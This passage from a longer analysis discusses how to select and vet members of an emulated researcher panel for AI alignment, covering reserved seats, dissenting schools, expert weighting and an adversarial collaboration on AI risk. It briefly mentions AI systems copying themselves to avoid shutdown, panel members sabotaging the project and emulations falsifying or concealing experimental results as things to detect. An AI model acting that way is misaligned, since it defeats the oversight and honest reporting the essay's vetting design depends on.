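Reserved places guarantee that a school is on the panel, whatever the vetters think of it, but they tend to lower the standard of selection, especially when the school is small. The top twelve of 1,200 candidates average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean rating. If a school of 40 people has two reserved seats, the project has to take its top 5%, who average about 2.1 standard deviations above the school's own mean. The best person in a school of ten is, on average, only 1.5 standard deviations above that school's mean.

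Small schools would also appeal to an infiltrator. It is easier to become the best-known member of a group of ten than of a group of a thousand, and the infiltrator could see from the reserved seats which group to join. A project could reduce this risk by counting only people who belonged to a school before the seats were announced.

Somebody must also decide what counts as a school. Researchers would have a reason to exaggerate small differences so that their group gets its own seat, and people who belong to no school might not get one at all. The list would soon be out of date, because new schools appear and old ones merge. Whether a dissenting school deserves a place is a separate question, which depends on how likely it is to be right about something the others miss.

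### Setting a standard, then choosing for difference

The project can instead set a minimum trust rating and then choose the most useful mixture of people who meet it. In the example with 1,200 candidates, if the minimum admits the top 10%, 120 people pass, and about twelve of them come from the optimistic half of the field. The project could therefore fill six of its twelve seats with optimists who meet the minimum, whereas the twelve highest-rated candidates would include 0.3 optimists on average.

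These optimists would have an average rating of about 1.6, compared with 2.67 for the top twelve. Suppose 5% of all candidates are bad picks and the rating predicts trustworthiness as well as a structured interview predicts job performance. A typical member of the top twelve would then have about a 0.1% chance of being a bad pick, and an optimist just over 0.5%. Replacing six top scorers with six optimists would raise the chance of at least one bad pick on the panel from about 1.5% to about 4%. This increase in risk is modest if the panel decides by majority rule but serious if each member can act alone.

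The extra risk may also not be real. If pessimists are no more trustworthy than optimists, the vetters' favouritism explains the whole correlation, and the ratings make optimists look worse than they are. After subtracting the part of each rating that a person's view predicts, the top twelve average about 1.7 and the optimists 1.8. In that case, the optimists would be at least as safe as the people they replaced. Ratings from a team that favours optimists would help test this.

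Evidence from research funding gives some support for using a standard. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers peer review system for awarding NIH grants is flawed*, NIH reviewers could tell projects in the top 20% from those in the bottom half, but within the top 20%, the highest-ranked projects were hardly more likely to become highly cited than the lowest-ranked. If vetting is similarly imprecise, the difference between the twelfth and fiftieth candidates may mean very little, and the project would lose almost nothing by choosing between them on other grounds. But the reviewers were judging science, and nobody knows where a trust rating stops being informative.

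Choosing people because their views differ creates its own problems. Some people have unusual views because they reason badly, so candidates should meet a standard of competence as well as one of trust. Candidates may also invent unusual views once they know that the project rewards them, so the project should judge their views by work they published before they knew. The selectors could also abuse their freedom to define a useful mixture. A lottery among everyone who passes would prevent that and stop an infiltrator from being sure of a seat, but in the example it would reduce the shift only from 1.6 to 1.05 standard deviations.

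This still seems the best of the remedies, because it needs no official list of schools and applies the same standard to everybody. But it can't help people who never entered the pool. For those who have written too little, the project could record long interviews like those Park and colleagues used, and have candidates talk through research problems as well as their lives. That would take many hours per person. The project should begin with people its advisers have never heard of, since the usual search would miss them.

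## Whether to include dissenting schools

A project that has set a minimum standard of trust and competence must still decide whether to include researchers whom most of the panel would consider badly wrong about the whole problem. These researchers often belong to a school, a group that shares basic assumptions about what the problem is and how to work on it. The value of including a dissenting school depends on how likely it is to be right and on whether its members would vote or only criticise.

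### What alignment researchers disagree about

*Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews held with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, at least partly, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two rejected it. Four thought AI would quickly become far more capable than humans once it could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Such a sudden jump would make alignment much harder because it would leave little time to notice and fix mistakes.

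The experts also disagreed about how much researchers can learn from current models. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Two of the seven wanted to focus on language models no matter how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist.

The interviewer also asked what the field had done wrong. Some experts complained of too much theory. Some blamed the field for supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race, while others blamed it for campaigning for an unhelpful pause. The last two complaints come from opposite views on whether anyone should be building advanced AI yet.

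AI has changed a great deal since those interviews, but similar disagreements appear in polls that the research group CaML ran in 2026. CaML asked 15 researchers and readers of an online forum whether most evidence of misalignment so far comes from models playing the part of a misaligned AI, and whether safety tests will become useless once models recognise them. Anyone who agrees with both statements has little reason to trust experiments on today's models. One respondent thought that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its successes, is very dangerous, that examining a model's inner workings probably won't be enough, and that hardly anyone is working on the basic theory of agents.

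Polls like these are a poor way to sort people into schools, though. One forum member said his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer after learning what a question meant.

The interviews have a different problem. The interviewer wanted a wide range of opinions, but nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential organisation whose leaders want the world to stop building ever more capable AI. Many of the experts criticised MIRI without anyone there to answer them. A project could easily end up with the same gap if nobody on its panel holds MIRI's views, even if every member has an opinion about them.

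### What a sincere dissenter adds

A dissenter is most useful when everyone else relies on the same assumption. The theory behind Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers had a 10% chance of being false. Twelve researchers who all accept that theory might check every experiment without ever testing the theory itself, while someone who rejects it would start by questioning the theory. The dissenter would be wrong about nine such theories in ten, but if their objections led to tests that exposed half of the false ones, the panel's risk of relying on a false theory would fall from 10% to 5%.

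Telling a copy of an existing member to play devil's advocate would take fewer resources, but experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues suggest that this works less well than genuine dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that were presented as other people's but had been written in advance by the experimenters. On the first ballot, she learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third person, B, either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was B's true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but both groups read the same arguments from B. Each participant then listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers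 counted them and separated her own ideas from paraphrases of what she had read.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) follows up an earlier study in which a devil's advocate, whose real opinion was unknown, mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. In the new study, some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know. The researchers judged the number and quality of the solutions people proposed as well as their thoughts. A sincere dissenter produced better results than all three kinds of advocate, even the one who believed the assigned position, so giving someone the role seems to weaken the effect of dissent.

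In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees the others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong. A dissenter who will usually be wrong can therefore still help. But more and better ideas don't guarantee a correct decision, and these experiments didn't involve experts who had spent years on a problem.

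Assigned dissent may still be better than none. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two forms of assigned dissent in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Some groups had a devil's advocate, who attacks the plan, while others used dialectical inquiry, which sets the plan against a rival based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer.

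Since B's arguments never changed, the effect of B's sincerity must have come from what the listeners believed about B. An upload of a real dissenter would presumably affect other uploads in the same way. A language-model imitation is a harder case, because a base model playing a dissenter is rather like a devil's advocate, and the other participants may know that. It also may not dissent much, since imitations tend to drift towards the average answer. The project should check how much an imitation dissents before including it.

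### What a mistaken school costs

Suppose the panel averages its members' estimates, and two schools give answers that are a distance d apart. One school is exactly right, and the probability that it is the dissenting school is q. If the dissenters have a share w of the weight, the average misses by wd when the majority is right and by (1 − w)d when the dissenters are right. The expected squared error is

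d²[(1 − q)w² + q(1 − w)²]

The error is smallest when the dissenters' share of the weight, w, equals their chance of being right, q. Without any dissenters, the error is qd², so including them helps only if w is less than 2q.

| Dissenters among twelve members | Error if q = 10% | Error if q = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100d² | 0.300d² |
| 1 | 0.090d² | 0.257d² |
| 2 | 0.094d² | 0.228d² |
| 3 | 0.113d² | 0.213d² |
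| 6 | 0.250d² | 0.250d² |

If a school has a 10% chance of being right, giving it one or two seats improves the average, but giving it three makes the average worse than having no dissenters. Equal representation makes the error two and a half times as large. Nobody knows what that chance is for a school of alignment research, and each school would probably give a high figure for itself.

Giving every school equal weight also gives people a reason to split their school. If two schools have half the seats each and one splits into three, its members can claim three-quarters of the seats. A project therefore needs a way to tell a real division from a change of label. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk from the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgments. A project could use these categories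 and count two groups as different schools only if they disagree about a fact, a cause or a moral judgment in a way that would change their advice. Disagreeing about a definition, such as what "human-level" means, would not be enough.

The combining rule can also make honest dissent very disruptive. If decisions must be unanimous, a member who thinks nobody should build such systems can veto every proposal to go ahead. Choosing that member isn't a mistake, and vetting for honesty wouldn't prevent the deadlock, because the objection is honest.

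### How other expert panels treat outliers

Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate experts for a study published in 1995, asking each for a range of probabilities instead of a single answer. The US Climate Change Science Program's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008) reports that all but one largely agreed on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The experts disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. Scientists had discussed climate sensitivity widely, so some of the agreement may have come from hearing the same figures. A project looking for hidden divisions could ask its candidates about questions the field rarely discusses.

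Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifteen experts expect 3°C of warming and one expects 0.5°C. The average is about 2.8°C, which almost hides the disagreement. Giving the two views equal weight would change the average to 1.75°C, which none of the experts expects, and would make one person's opinion look like half the field's.

The US Climate Change Science Program recommends choosing experts from every relevant school because the outlier may be right. For the same reason, it advises that in many cases their answers should not be combined. It recommends that analysts instead work out what would follow if each expert were right, and see whether the decision changes. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, adds that when experts use very different models of the science, a combined answer may represent no one's judgment.

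A consensus can also hide doubts within the mainstream. When Morgan and two colleagues interviewed 24 leading experts on how airborne particles affect the climate, 13 thought the true value of the effect could lie clearly below the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later published. Morgan has advised the IPCC to interview its authors individually before they start on a joint judgment.

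To estimate seismic hazard in the United States, Robert Budnitz and colleagues developed a procedure that separates experts who advocate particular models from experts who evaluate all of them. The advocates present their models to a panel of evaluators and debate its members. The panel advises on how to represent the opinion of the whole scientific community. A technical facilitator then combines the data and interpretations into a single estimate with its uncertainty, and defends the result together with the panel. The procedure can take weeks or more of each expert's time, which would matter much less for emulations that run quickly.

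The seismic guidance also allows evaluators to give an outlier much less than an equal share of the weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) quotes the guidance's example of a panel of five, in which the outlier might deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if the aim is to represent the community. If four experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the outlier puts it at 50%, equal weights give 10.8%, while giving the outlier a weight of 1/100 yields 1.5%. The lower figure represents the community better, but it is closer to the true probability only if the community is right.

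Cooke and Goossens prefer to weight experts by performance. Analysts ask each expert to answer questions in the expert's field with ranges, using questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten scores well, particularly if the ranges are narrow, and an expert who scores too badly gets no weight. An unpopular expert can therefore receive a large weight. Cooke's comparison of 62 studies, in Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, favours this method over equal weights. However, Cooke invented the method, and other specialists doubt that such weighting is wise. Cooke and Goossens accept that the method doesn't work when nobody can find relevant questions with known answers.

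The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 takes a more political approach, requiring advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and the work to be done. It doesn't define fair balance or set quotas, so the agency that forms a committee has to decide which viewpoints matter. Agencies also distinguish between experts, who give their own judgment and must follow conflict-of-interest rules, and representatives, who speak openly for an outside group. A panel project could copy that distinction, but the balance rule is little help in deciding how many seats a school of thought deserves.

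### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Opposing schools might need no special treatment if they could persuade each other. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they could, using an adversarial collaboration. In this method, scientists on opposite sides jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*).

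In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project that brought together eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, and two were experts. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would do most to change their minds about AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100.

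The sceptics' median estimate of that risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. The groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, which both considered about 90% likely.

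The sceptics and the worried experts differed more in their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with median estimates of 30% and 40% for a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI.

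One of the strongest cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of their top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. This supports the suspicion that near-term questions can't settle which school is right about distant ones. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters giving only a 9.7% chance to achievements that happened. That should lower confidence in the superforecasters' predictions about AI capabilities, but it doesn't show that the worried experts are right about catastrophe.

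A panel that includes both schools should therefore expect to stay divided, and its answer may depend mainly on how it combines opinions. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. If everyone gave their own group's figure and the panel used the median, the answer would be either 20% or 0.12%, depending on which group had at least one more member.

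The disagreement doesn't always matter, though. Suppose those figures were estimates of the chance that releasing a certain AI system would cause a catastrophe that a delay would prevent. Both schools should choose the delay if the catastrophe is more than about 830 times as bad as the delay, and the release if it is less than five times as bad. The project needs to know who is right only if the ratio falls between those limits.

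Emulations could argue for much longer than 80 hours, and Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether more time would help. But one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. An emulation running far faster than the living members of its school would rarely learn that any of them had done so, so it might keep its opinion longer than the original researcher would.

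### Telling disagreement from dishonesty

People who fail to persuade someone with a careful argument may start looking for a hidden motive. One reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' summary suggested that people worried about AI may be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The reader thought the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. Someone who vetted researchers with this reasoning would distrust those worried about AI before checking how any of them had behaved.

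Ordinary signs of reliability can also mislead vetters. The sceptics in the collaboration met more deadlines and communicated more by email, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that they may have been more conscientious. Most of them were experienced forecasters doing a forecasting task, so their habits may have had little to do with their opinions. But if vetters treat punctuality as evidence of honesty, they may favour sceptics without meaning to.

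Some suspicion of dissenters is reasonable, because someone who thinks the project endangers humanity has a reason to sabotage it. But supporters who think it is humanity's best hope also have a reason to hide a result that would stop it. The vetters should be equally strict in investigating whether members of either group would deceive colleagues for a good cause.

Vetters can test their own fairness with pairs of interview transcripts. The two versions in each pair describe the same past conduct in the same tone, but the candidate is pessimistic about alignment in one and optimistic in the other. Different vetters rate each version for trustworthiness. About 64 independent ratings of each version would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a bias of half a standard deviation. Few projects will have that many vetters, but each vetter could rate several different transcripts.

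When vetters examine a candidate's past, they should look for conduct that every school would interpret the same way, such as correcting a published mistake or reporting an experiment that went badly for the candidate's own theory. They can also ask candidates to state the opposing case and have the other school mark it. This tests understanding more than honesty, since a good liar could do well and an honest person can leave things out. A reader of the collaboration's results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case omitted the first point in that group's own version, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

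Emulation allows a more direct test. The project can give an emulated researcher an experiment that supports its school, restore it to its earlier state, and then give it an equally good experiment with the opposite result. An honest partisan may criticise the unwelcome experiment much more harshly, but will report the figures accurately and explain the criticism. Morgan saw something similar in his interviews when a colleague reminded experts of contrary findings. They often replied that they knew the work but doubted how that group had calibrated its instrument. Such a reply may be biased, but anyone can check it. An emulation that changes the figures or conceals the experiment fails the test, whatever its opinions.

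### Three roles for a dissenter

A dissenter can be a full member of the panel, an emulated critic without a vote, or a living adviser whom the project doesn't emulate.

| Role | Influence on decisions | Harm a bad pick could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Votes and arguments | Cast false votes and mislead colleagues | A mistaken school gains weight |
| Critic without a vote | Arguments | Mislead colleagues and waste their time | The members can ignore the critic |
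| Living adviser | Arguments, at human speed | Mislead the panel or leak its secrets | Too slow for most decisions |

Full membership makes most sense when the panel decides by majority and the dissenting school has a substantial chance of being right. It also protects the school from colleagues who listen to its arguments but vote as they had already intended. But the project has to decide how many seats the school deserves and vet the dissenters as thoroughly as everyone else.

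A critic's job is much like that of the advocates in the seismic procedure. The project can appoint critics from several schools without estimating how likely each school is to be right, since adding critics doesn't change the vote count. Having no vote matters little when a critic can demonstrate a mistake. It matters more on questions that nobody can settle by demonstration, which are the ones schools disagree on most.

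The project could make up for some of this by letting the critic demand a written answer to any objection and a limited number of new experiments each month. The limit would stop a hostile critic from delaying the work indefinitely. The critic should also be free to agree with the panel. Nemeth's results suggest that people respond less to someone who has to object, and a critic who attacks every proposal may soon seem like a devil's advocate, even if the objections are sincere.

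A living adviser may be the only choice when a dissenter refuses to be copied, as many opponents of the plan presumably would. The adviser can give their views directly rather than through an imperfect imitation, and can keep up with colleagues outside the project. Unlike an emulation on the project's own computers, a living adviser can also resign and warn the public. This is a useful safeguard if the panel goes wrong, but the project has to trust the adviser with its secrets.

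Speed is the main difficulty. If the panel runs 100 times faster than a human, it does 100 days' work while the adviser spends one day on a question. The adviser can therefore review only a few decisions, and the project should choose those that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a new AI system. The panel would have to wait for the answer, but a delay of a few days is acceptable for such a decision.

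A dissenter who agrees to be emulated as a critic can also advise the project. Each week, the dissenter could read a sample of the emulation's objections and mark where they would have argued differently. If the marks increasingly showed the emulation giving in too easily, the project's staff would know that it was drifting towards the majority view.
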